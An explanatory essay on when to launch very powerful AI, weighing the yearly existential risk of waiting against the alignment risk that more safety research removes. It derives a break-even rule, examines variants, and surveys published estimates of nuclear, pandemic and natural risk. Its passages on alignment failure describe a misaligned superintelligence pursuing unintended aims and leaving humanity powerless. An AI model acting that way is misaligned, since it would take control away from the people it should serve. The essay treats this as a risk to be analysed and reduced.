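# Comparing the annual cost of stagnation with the risk reduction bought by delaying AI

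## State risk, transition risk and the cost of waiting

Very powerful artificial intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly every task, could destroy human civilisation or help to protect it. Anyone able to build such a system has to decide whether and when to launch it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but it also leaves time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a successful AI might have helped to prevent. Choosing a launch date means weighing the danger of launching against the danger of waiting. The arithmetic is fairly simple once the terms and units are clear.

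On both sides of the comparison, the outcome to avoid is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives two examples short of extinction, a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be the worst event in history, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The yearly chance of existential catastrophe is therefore much lower than the yearly chance of a terrible war.

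State risk is the chance of catastrophe that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk*. Because each year without a defence adds to the risk, there is reason, other things being equal, to get one working soon.

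Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from moving to a new condition, here from launching very powerful AI. Suppose a laboratory has a finished system, and switching it on carries a 20% chance of disaster. If the laboratory leaves the system unchanged for ten years and then switches it on, the chance is still 20%, but if engineers spend those years finding and fixing faults, the chance falls. So the existence of a transition risk is not in itself a reason to hurry or to delay, because the effect of waiting depends on what people do with the time.

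AI may never have a single launch day. Nick Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but expects his reasoning to carry over to a gradual series of advances and deployments. It probably does, but some dangers from AI, such as misuse of systems already on the market, grow with every year those systems are available. These dangers behave like state risk even though AI is the cause.

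The main worry about the launch itself is alignment failure, in which powerful AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. Ord points out that chimpanzees are clever, but their fate now depends on humans, whose power comes from their mental abilities rather than their strength. A machine that surpassed humans in those abilities might leave them in the chimpanzees' position, unless its goals matched human goals. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that researchers working on the problem had found it much harder than one might have thought.

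The failure probability, R, is the chance that launching powerful AI at a given date ends in catastrophe, and R0 is its value if the launch is today. Any figure for R rests on indirect evidence and judgement, because R can't be measured through repeated trials. Ord remarks in the same interview that a scientist might want a thousand trials to pin down a one-in-a-hundred outcome, but after an existential catastrophe nobody would be left to run another trial. The rate of safety progress, r, is the proportion by which R falls each year. If r is 10% a year, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year and about 16% after two.

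### Where the distinction came from

Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called them state risks and step risks. The EA Forum entry credits him with the idea but also cites a mention by the philosopher Nick Beckstead in July 2013. Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) and replaced "step risk" with "transition risk", the name now in wider use. In his questions to Ord, Fitch said that in practice people should deal with state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible. It is impossible to do both with powerful AI, because it is a transition that could also shorten the world's exposure to several state risks.

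The entry also concludes, somewhat questionably, that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions and little from staying put. It reasons that natural dangers tend to be state risks, that human-made dangers tend to be transition risks, and that human-made dangers account for most existential risk. Nuclear weapons fit this badly. Inventing them was a transition, but the risk of nuclear war has accumulated every year that the arsenals have existed. Engineered pandemics will also become a state risk if the skill to make a dangerous pathogen becomes common. These human-made state risks make up nearly the whole cost of waiting.

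### Stagnation and the hazard rate

Stagnation is a long period of little or no technological progress, in which present dangers persist without new means of reducing them. It is the natural baseline for evaluating delay because it assumes the rest of the world stays the same as time passes. The hazard rate, h, measures the risk in this baseline as the probability per year of existential catastrophe from causes other than the launch of powerful AI.

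Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how permanent stagnation affects the chance of survival. The hazard rate in their model depends on the level of technology and is always above zero, and the chance of surviving to a given date falls as the total hazard up to that date grows. If technology stays at any one level, the hazard rate stays constant, so the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero. They give the example of a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

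That result concerns an unlimited time horizon, so it is weak evidence about a pause of five or ten years. With h at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a decade is 99%, a century about 90%, and a thousand years about 37%. A civilisation that is certain to fail eventually can still be very likely to survive the next few decades. How long it can wait without running a large risk depends on the size of h.

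Stagnation in this sense is a temporary period of exposure, and its cost is the chance that something terrible happens before it ends. It differs from permanent stagnation, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) classes as an existential catastrophe in its own right. In that case humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have reached, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks all further change, or because civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering. Temporary stagnation also differs from a pause in AI development alone, during which vaccine research would continue, and so would the research that makes pathogens easier to engineer. The hazard rate could therefore fall or rise during such a pause, and a constant h is only the simplest assumption.

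### Putting the risks into the same units

Writers on existential risk quote it per century, per decade or per year, often without much fuss about which. To convert, start from survival. If h is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself ten times. A state risk of 1% per decade means a 99% chance of surviving the decade, so

(1 − h)^10 = 0.99, which gives h = 1 − 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.001005.

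That is 0.1005% a year. Simply dividing 1% by ten gives 0.1%, and no estimate of existential risk is anywhere near precise enough for the difference to matter. In general, for a risk P over T years, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). The shortcut of dividing P by T works well while P is small and gets worse as P grows:

| Risk as quoted | Simple division, per year | Exact conversion, per year |
|---|---|---|
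| 1% per decade | 0.100% | 0.1005% |
| 10% per century | 0.100% | 0.105% |
| 20% per century | 0.200% | 0.223% |
| 50% per century | 0.500% | 0.691% |

The shortcut also fails in the other direction. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century rather than 100%, because a catastrophe can happen only once and each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier years.

This conversion gives an average yearly rate, which hides changes in risk over time. The danger of nuclear war, for example, was surely higher in some weeks of October 1962 than in most years since. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk for the century at 10–20%, relying heavily on subjective judgement. That is roughly 0.1–0.2% a year, but those totals include the risk from machine intelligence itself. Using them unadjusted as the risk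 of delaying AI would count the danger of AI as a reason to build it sooner.

The conversion matters most when someone compares the risk added by a delay with the risk it removes. Suppose stagnation carries a state risk of 1% per decade, and one extra year of safety work would cut the probability of failure from 20% to 19.5%. The one-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of state risk and cuts the failure probability by 0.5 points, so it removes about five times as much risk as it adds. Comparing the ten-year figure of 1% with the 0.5-point reduction from one year of work would overstate the added risk by a factor of ten and make the delay look harmful.

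Percentages are also easy to confuse with percentage points. If r is 10% a year, a year of work reduces a 20% failure probability by 2 percentage points, but a 1% failure probability by only 0.1 points. State risk adds roughly the same amount each year in both cases, so delay is much more worthwhile when the launch is dangerous.

### What lost time is worth

The discussion so far has not counted what is lost by waiting. Delaying powerful AI by a year might mean a year without the medicines and wealth it would bring. If the technology would eventually let humanity spread to other stars, the delay would also mean one year less of that larger civilisation. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom took this loss seriously but argued that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

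A rough calculation makes the number look less odd. Suppose the future could last a billion years, about as long as Earth should stay habitable, and every year of it is equally valuable. Raising the probability of getting that future by one percentage point is then worth 1% of it, or ten million years. Bostrom made the same point a decade later, calling a delay of even several million years "brief". A civilisation that cannot travel faster than light would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually get, so it would lose little by starting late.

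The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived. People can reasonably reject either premise, but if both hold, lost time hardly matters. The ten-million-year figure counts only that lost time and leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the delay. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, about ten years of waiting would cancel the whole percentage point of risk reduction that the delay was supposed to bring. Natural hazards alone would allow a much longer delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these amount to less than one chance in 870,000 a year, at which rate cancelling the percentage point would take at least 8,700 years. On this way of counting, most of the risk of waiting comes from hazards that people have created.

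That way of counting is the impersonal view, which includes everyone who might ever live, so humanity's long-run survival dominates. Bostrom condensed it into a rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The person-affecting view instead counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who dies of cancer during a ten-year delay adds almost nothing to a total that includes trillions of possible descendants, but such deaths matter a great deal on the person-affecting view, which makes delay much worse. The impersonal view makes the problem simpler, because state risk and the risk of a failed launch both threaten humanity's survival, and a percentage point of one is about as bad as a percentage point of the other. On that view, the right timing depends only on whether a year of waiting removes more alignment risk than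 it adds in state risk.

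## The break-even rule for one more year of delay

Damon Binder turned that comparison into a formula in 2021. His model is minimalist, as Bostrom says, but its central condition reappears in later, more elaborate work. In the model, a single decision-maker can launch very powerful AI at any moment. Until the launch, the world faces the hazard rate h. At the launch, the AI either fails, which is an existential catastrophe, or succeeds, which ends all existential risk. The decision-maker cares only about the probability of success.

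The running example assumes h = 0.1% a year, a 10% probability of failure for a launch today (R0), and safety progress of 10% a year (r). These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

### From one year to the best launch date

A launch today has a 90% chance of success. If the decision-maker waits a year, research cuts the risk of failure from 10% to 9%, which raises the launch's chance of success to 91%. But the world has a 99.9% chance of surviving that year, so the overall chance of success is 0.999 × 0.91, or about 90.9%. The research adds 1 percentage point and the year of exposure subtracts about 0.09 percentage points, so waiting is clearly better.

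The same reasoning covers any launch date. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of surviving until time t is e^(−ht), and the chance of a good outcome from launching at t is

V(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − R(t)).

To see whether a little more waiting helps, differentiate with respect to t:

V′(t) = e^(−ht) × [−R′(t) − h(1 − R(t))].

Here −R′(t) is the speed at which the failure probability is falling. The factor in front is always positive, so the sign depends on the bracket, and waiting pays as long as

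−R′(t) > h(1 − R(t)).

In words, another year is worthwhile while the yearly fall in R exceeds the hazard rate times the chance that the launch would succeed.

This much holds for any pattern of safety progress. To get a break-even risk, Binder adds the assumption that R falls exponentially, so that R(t) = R0 × e^(−rt) and the yearly fall is r × R. Early years of research then remove more risk than later ones. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives rR* = h(1 − R*), and therefore

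R* = h / (h + r).

In the worked case R* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. The time it takes to get there is ln(R0/R*)/r, which comes to about 23 years. (Strictly, a continuous rate of 10% leaves a risk of 9.05% after one year rather than 9%. Bostrom converts the annual figure exactly in his own model. Doing the same here would move R* to 0.94% and the wait to 22.4 years, a difference that no real estimate of these quantities could support.)

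| Years of delay | Failure probability at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of success | Gain from another year (points) | Cost of another year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 100% | 90.0% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
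| 50 | 0.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 105 | about 0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | about 0 | 0.10 |

The optimal delay raises the chance of success from 90% to about 97%, and roughly four-fifths of that improvement comes in the first ten years. The curve is very flat around the optimum, so launching after 30 years instead of 23 loses only about a fifth of a point. Launching too early is worse than launching too late. In this case, an error of 23 years loses nearly 7 points if the launch is early and a little over 1 if it is late.

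R* does not depend on R0, so a higher R0 means a longer wait to reach the same threshold. With r at 10%, each doubling of R0 adds about seven years. The last row of the table also applies more generally. Even if research eventually removed all the alignment risk, the chance of success could not exceed the chance of surviving the wait, so any delay longer than −ln(1 − R0)/h, here about 105 years, is worse than launching today.

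Bostrom correctly sums up Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, h. That rate is the proportional growth rate of the chance of success, 1 − R, but it is easy to mistake for r. Someone who compared r with h would find 10% against 0.1% in every row of the table and conclude that humanity should wait forever.

Testing one year at a time can also reject a delay that is worthwhile as a whole. Suppose research achieves nothing for four years and then, in the fifth, halves the risk from 10% to 5%. The first year fails the test because it loses 0.09 points and gains none, but the full five years pass because they lose about 0.45 points and gain 5. A delay of T years is worthwhile if (1 − R(T))/(1 − R(0)) exceeds e^(hT). The yearly rule is reliable only when progress is smooth and slows down over time, as exponential progress does.

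### Why waiting costs less when the launch is dangerous

The factor people most often leave out of the rule is (1 − R), on the cost side. If 10,000 copies of the world all wait a year, with R at 10% and a hazard rate of 0.1%, ten of them end during that year. One of those ten would have failed at launch anyway, so the delay loses nine good futures. The year's research also turns about a hundred failed launches into successes.

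If R were 60%, six of the ten worlds would have failed at launch, so the delay would have prevented only four good futures. With h at 0.1%, a year of waiting has to reduce the risk by 0.08 percentage points when R is 20%, but only 0.04 points when R is 60%. The threshold falls as R rises because leaving stagnation is a gain only if the AI transition succeeds.

Counting all of h against delay makes little difference when R is small, but it overstates the harm of delay by a factor of 2.5 when R is 60% and by a factor of 10 when R is 90%. People who think AI is very dangerous and also worry a great deal about nuclear war and pandemics are the most likely to make a serious error here. A high R makes those other dangers a much weaker reason to launch, but these people may feel that the two dangers cancel out.

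A high R also raises the gain from waiting. Under exponential progress, the ratio of gain to cost is r/h multiplied by the odds of failure, R/(1 − R). Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile as long as the odds of failure exceed h/r, which is 1/100 in the worked case. Raising R from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds of failure, and so the ratio of gain to cost, by six.

This calculation assumes the two dangers are independent, so worlds that end during the wait would have been as likely as the others to fail at launch. That may overstate the loss from waiting, because a world with poor international relations is probably more prone to both nuclear war and a careless launch. If so, more than a fraction R of the worlds lost during the wait would have failed at launch anyway, and the true loss from waiting is less than h(1 − R). Nobody has good data on how strong the connection is.

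### Partial success, partial failure and a floor

Binder's two outcomes are stark. It is fairly easy to soften them and see what happens to the threshold.

Suppose first that a successful AI removes only a fraction f of the state risk, leaving a hazard of (1 − f)h afterwards. Because some risk now continues after success, the thing to maximise is the chance of surviving to some distant date T. For a launch at time t, that chance is

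e^(−ht) × (1 − R(t)) × e^(−(1−f)h(T−t)) = e^(−(1−f)hT) × e^(−fht) × (1 − R(t)).

The first factor on the right does not depend on the launch date, because the world faces that part of the risk whatever anyone decides. The rest is Binder's formula with fh in place of h. The loss from a year's delay becomes f × h × (1 − R), and the break-even risk becomes fh/(fh + r). If AI would remove half of the state risk, R* falls from about 1% to 0.5% and the best delay grows from 23 years to 30.

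Bostrom's launch-time formula gives nearly the same threshold. He maximises expected remaining years of life, with one death rate before AI and a lower one after it. Replacing a person's death rate with a civilisation's hazard gives a threshold of fh/(h + r), which is almost equal to fh/(fh + r) when h is much smaller than r. If the hazard after success is zero, the threshold is exactly Binder's R*.

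The size of f depends partly on what counts as success. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that an aligned superintelligence would by definition pose no risk itself and be powerful enough to eliminate all other risks. That definition makes f equal to 1, but it also requires a higher R, because a system that permanently ends every danger is harder to achieve than a launch that merely avoids disaster. An analyst has to use the same definition of success for both f and R. If a successful AI needs five years to bring other dangers under control, those years lower the overall chance of survival but don't favour any launch date, because they follow the launch whenever it happens.

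A failed transition may also be less than a total loss. Let a failure be worth a fraction v of a success. The value of launching at t is then e^(−ht) × [1 − (1 − v)R(t)], and the same steps as before give

R* = h / [(1 − v)(h + r)].

If a failure preserves half the value of a success, the acceptable risk doubles to about 2% and the best delay falls to 16 years. Both change because research prevents a smaller loss, while a catastrophe during stagnation would be just as bad.

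Whether v is above zero depends heavily on the moral standard. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and he suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected fraction of people who die. That matters a great deal for people alive today. It matters much less on the impersonal view, because survivors who had permanently lost control of their future would still have suffered an existential catastrophe, so v would stay close to zero even if nobody died. A failure that left civilisation able to recover and try again would have a high v on either view. v can also be negative. If a failed launch led to vast and lasting suffering, as bad as success is good, v would be −1 and the acceptable risk would fall by half.

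The last variant is a floor, F, that no amount of delay removes. Perhaps nobody can verify the aims of a system smarter than its testers beyond a certain level of confidence, or perhaps there is always some chance that its owners will misuse it. Only the part of the risk above the floor then declines, so the yearly gain is r(R − F), and break-even comes at

R* = F + (1 − F) × h/(h + r).

If the worked case has a risk floor of 5%, delay cannot remove half of the original risk. The best delay is then about 17 years, with a launch risk of 5.9% and a 92.5% chance of success. A decision-maker who insisted on the basic model's 1% threshold would never launch, and with a constant hazard rate, permanent delay also ends in catastrophe.

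| Case (h = 0.1%, r = 10%, R0 = 10%) | Gain from the first year (points) | Cost of the first year (points) | Break-even risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.0% | 23 years |
| AI removes half of state risk | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.5% | 30 years |
| Failure keeps half the value of success | 0.50 | 0.095 | 2.0% | 16 years |
| Floor of 5% | 0.50 | 0.090 | 5.9% | 17 years |

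In all four cases, the first year of delay does at least five times as much good as harm. When to stop waiting depends heavily on the variant, and R* varies by a factor of twelve across the table. A break-even risk would therefore make a poor fixed safety standard. It depends on how fast the risk is still falling, as well as on how large it is.

### Comparing rates, not levels

One shortcut is to compare AI risk with the sum of other existential risks. McAleese concludes that delay will tend to reduce total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to that sum, and will tend to increase it otherwise.

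Part of his argument is better because it compares yearly rates, as the rule requires. He guesses that an AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would remove about 1 percentage point. He compares this with the state risks, using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry about one chance in a thousand per century, and natural risks much less, which adds up to about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year of delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. Allowing for the factor (1 − R), which he omits, would double that ratio.

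McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for dangers from future technologies, such as engineered pandemics, to get about 8% for the century. He compares this with Ord's 10% for AI and concludes that the two risks are similar and the case for delay is uncertain. But neither figure shows how much a year of delay would change the risk. That can be calculated from his own numbers, and the result is much clearer. Spread evenly, 8% a century is about 0.083% a year, and multiplying by (1 − R) with R at 50% gives an added risk of about 0.04 percentage points. The year of research reduces AI risk by 1 point, more than twenty times as much.

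Comparing the levels of the two risks can give the wrong answer. Suppose the failure probability is 5% and the other risks are 8% a century, so that AI is the smaller danger and McAleese's test favours speed. If research cuts the failure probability by 10% a year, another year of delay gains 0.5 points and loses about 0.08 to the other risks, so delay is better. Now suppose the failure probability is 50%, six times the other risks, but research cuts it by only 0.05% a year. Another year then gains 0.025 points and loses about 0.04, so launching is better even though AI is by far the larger danger.

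McAleese has a serious reason for treating future technologies separately. Many of them are also transition risks, whose danger may come all at once. If AI comes early, humanity may have to face only the AI transition without help, because an aligned superintelligence could help it through the others. Otherwise, humanity may have to get through those transitions alone and then face AI anyway. He calls launching AI early for this reason "reordering", and notes that its main problem is that it leaves less time for alignment work.

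The rule can account for one-off risks if they are counted as the extra risk that a particular delay would cause. For example, a new biotechnology might arrive in year seven of the worked case, with a one-off risk of one in thirty that a successful AI would have prevented. (One in thirty is Ord's figure for engineered pandemics over the whole century, so putting it into a single year is a severe assumption.) Launching just before year seven, with R still at 5%, gives a 94.4% chance of success. Waiting until year 23 lowers R to 1% but exposes the world to the biotechnology risk first, so the chance of success is 93.5%, and launching early is better. If the biotechnology arrived in year three, though, launching just before it would give only a 92.3% chance of success, and it would be better to accept the one-off risk and wait. The answer changes because research after year three would remove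 more alignment risk than research after year seven.

McAleese's figures also show that the best length of delay depends heavily on whether progress is linear or exponential. He expects diminishing returns to research, but guesses that more researchers and more relevant work will offset them, so that risk falls by about a point every year. With linear progress and h at 0.1%, each year of delay reduces risk by far more than h until the problem is solved. There is no break-even risk above zero, and the best plan is to wait the full 50 years, for a 95% chance of success. If progress is exponential with the same first-year gain, r is 2%. The best launch then comes after about 118 years, at a risk of nearly 5%, and the chance of success is only 85%. A decision-maker could not tell the two cases apart from the first year's results alone, but the first year of delay is right in both. This makes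 the yearly test much more dependable than any long-range schedule.

### One date, one decision-maker, one hazard rate

Binder's model also leaves out some features of the real decision. A changing hazard rate is the easiest to add, because the yearly test can use the current value of h. If an international crisis raised h to 1% for a year, the loss from waiting in the worked case would rise from 0.09 points to 0.9, almost enough to cancel the gain. The formula for R*, however, requires a constant h. When the hazard varies, there may be several good launch dates with worse ones between them, as in the biotechnology example.

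The model also treats R as known. Bostrom points out that if tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the decision-maker should choose a policy that responds to the evidence rather than a single launch date. Suppose the 10% risk in the worked case is an average, and the system is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 19% risk. Without further information, waiting 23 years is still best and succeeds with a probability of 96.7%. An immediate and perfectly reliable test would raise that to 97.6%, because the decision-maker could launch the safer system almost at once and hold the dangerous one back for about 30 years. Most of the improvement comes from launching the safer system sooner. Real tests are neither immediate nor perfect, so they would capture only part of it.

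Assuming a single launch date is a bigger simplification. Bostrom notes that nobody can launch such a system yet, so for now delay means slower development while capable but less powerful models are already running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this gradual process. Catastrophe can come from operating the current model, which is a state risk, or from advancing to a stronger one, which is a transition risk. In Gan's analysis, slowing down prolongs exposure to each model's state risk and reduces transition risk only if safety research makes progress in the extra time, so a pause without that progress only adds risk.

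Gan's test for a short pause multiplies the proportion of later hazard that a month of research removes by the total hazard still ahead, and compares the result with the hazard of standing still for that month. This is Binder's rule in different units, which is why the factor (1 − R) is missing. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, A, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−A). If research shrinks A by a proportion m each year, R falls by (1 − R) × m × A. Comparing that fall with h × (1 − R) cancels the common factor and leaves m × A > h, so these units need no separate correction for futures that would have failed anyway.

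Gan illustrates the test with a scenario whose main numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, going from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outclasses top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the usual level of effort, a month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard, so a month's pause at the start removes about 0.119 units of hazard and adds 0.002. By about month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and little later hazard remains for research to reduce. These figures depend on one group's judgements and a fitted rate of research progress, so they don't show that real pauses would work this well. They do show that the state risk in the rule can come from AI itself and can rise very quickly.

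The assumption of a single decision-maker probably does the most to flatter delay. In Binder's model, R keeps falling until the decision-maker chooses to launch. With several developers, each year of waiting brings some chance, c, that somebody else launches first with a more dangerous system. If the failure probability of that system is Rc, waiting pays only while

−R′(t) > h(1 − R) + c(Rc − R).

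If R is 10%, a one-in-ten yearly chance that a rival launches at a risk of 30% adds 2 percentage points to the risk of waiting. That is twice the reduction from a year of research, so a delay that is plainly right for a decision-maker with no rivals becomes a mistake for a developer who delays while rivals continue. Gan does not model rivals directly but represents them by a fixed limit on how late development may run. Decision-makers may also use different hazard rates, since a government that fears for its own survival may replace h with a larger number and accept a riskier launch than would be best for humanity.

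## How much existential risk stagnation carries per decade

The worked examples so far use a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, or about 1% per decade, because it is a round number. Published estimates of existential risk from causes other than AI range from roughly that rate down to almost a hundredth of it. They vary because researchers disagree about dangers that people have created or may soon create. Natural dangers account for hardly any of the variation.

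### The natural background rate

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to put a limit on the natural extinction rate, which it assumes is constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years. At one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.001% per decade, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, so the natural rate is probably lower than that.

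One objection is survivorship bias, since nobody would be around to study a record that had ended early. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that a species must pass some further step, such as language or writing, before it can study its own past. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the bias can raise their bounds by no more than a factor of about two. In a very dangerous world, the survivors would be those who took the step quickly, so they would look back on a short history. The bias is severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed and very long time, which they find implausible.

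Seth Baum, a risk researcher, has a different worry, reported in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), that the bound ignores how natural threats would interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on power grids or on grain from other continents. His objection is fair for collapse but weaker for extinction, and even ten times the bound would add only 0.01% per decade.

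The same method barely limits estimates of nuclear risk, because the record is too short. Under the statistical "rule of three", an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. After 77 years of nuclear weapons, forecasters in 2022 could use this to rule out a yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe above about 4%, which still allows a one-in-three chance per decade. Estimates of the risk from human-made dangers rely mostly on judgement.

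### Judgements about human-made dangers

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are one scholar's considered opinion, and he claims only the right order of magnitude for them. As McAleese lists them, the large items per century are one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in thirty for unforeseen human-made dangers and one in fifty for other human-made dangers. Adding the much smaller figures for nuclear war, environmental damage and nature, and treating all of them as independent, gives 8.7% a century, or 0.91% per decade. (Starting from Ord's overall figure of one in six and taking out his one in ten for AI gives 7.4% a century. Rounding alone could explain the gap.)

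Engineered pandemics make up 37% of that non-AI total, unforeseen and other human-made dangers make up 59%, and nuclear war makes up about 1%. So nearly all of Ord's hazard rate comes from technologies that are immature or do not exist yet. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report criticism that his pandemic figure is too high, and cite other researchers who consider human extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but cannot rule it out.

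In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The participants argued in teams for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

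The tournament defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. Ord's existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, which explains some of the gap between his numbers and the tournament's. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). For extinction caused by AI, Hadshar gives 3% and 0.38%. Subtracting leaves roughly 3% and 0.6% for everything else, or 0.39% and 0.08% per decade. These estimates are crude because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference, and because the 3% for AI comes only from AI specialists, whereas the 6% comes from all the experts.

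Adding up the named non-AI causes gives lower totals. Superforecasters put 0.074% on nuclear extinction by 2100, 0.012% on pathogens and 0.004% on other natural disasters, for a total of 0.09%, or 0.012% per decade. The nuclear specialists' 0.55% and the biologists' 1.01% add up to about 1.6%, or 0.20% per decade. So most of the superforecasters' non-AI risk isn't assigned to any named cause. They may have been allowing for unknown dangers, as Ord does, or they may have been reluctant to put the chance of extinction much below 1%.

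Karger himself says that nobody yet knows how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and the spread of forecasts within the tournament supports him. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the individual forecasts to yearly rates and excludes those of exactly zero. Even then, one forecast in twenty is below about one in eight million a year, a thousandth of the superforecasters' median.

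Ord and the superforecasters both put the risk from nuclear war at about 0.01% per decade. Their estimates for engineered pathogens differ by a factor of more than 200, with Ord at 0.34% and the superforecasters at 0.0013%, so much of the disagreement about h is about biology. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes the main disagreements among forecasters. Many saw little reason for anyone to use a weapon that cannot be aimed, while others pointed to groups that want to kill everyone and to states without nuclear weapons that want a deterrent. They also disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious enough.

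The biologists' median estimate of 1% for engineered pathogens deserves less weight than expert estimates usually do, because only seven biologists answered the final survey and the organisers had recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk.

### Catastrophes that people would probably survive

Much higher estimates exist, but most are for smaller disasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, or about 2.5% and 0.5% per decade. Ten million deaths would be horrific, but more than 99.8% of humanity would survive.

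The XPT used a higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance of causing that by 2100 and superforecasters 4%, or 1.1% and 0.5% per decade. The 0.5% matches the superforecasters' figure for 10 million deaths in the other survey, even though the XPT's threshold is some 80 times higher. The two surveys had different participants and took place two years apart, but this mismatch is a good reason not to read much into the second digit of any estimate.

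Together, the median extinction and catastrophe forecasts imply that if a nuclear catastrophe on the tournament's definition occurred, the chance of extinction would be about one in 15 according to experts and one in 54 according to superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, the figures are one in three and one in 80. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* attributes much of the disagreement to doubts about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities darkens and cools the world. Forecasters also noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Climate modellers disagree too. In ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins' review, one team expects more than five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, while another expects far less soot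 and milder effects.

Public reports sometimes make the same distinction. A *Lancet* commission identified 17 catastrophic threats to human health this century, only two of which had "extinction potential", according to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026). The two are nuclear conflict and malicious AI use, according to the headline of *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026).

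For epidemics, the recent estimates concern events further still from extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median of 0.2% from a follow-up survey, which used a slightly broader definition that also included epidemics causing $1 trillion in damage. COVID-19 killed many times 100,000 people without threatening human survival. Using these rates as h in the break-even rule would therefore greatly overstate the cost of delay.

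| Estimate | Method | As quoted | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extinction or existential catastrophe* | | | |
| Natural risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Length of survival so far | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 0.0011% |
| All non-AI risks, Ord | One scholar's judgement | 8.7% a century, combined | 0.91% |
| Engineered pandemics, Ord | One scholar's judgement | 1 in 30 a century | 0.34% |
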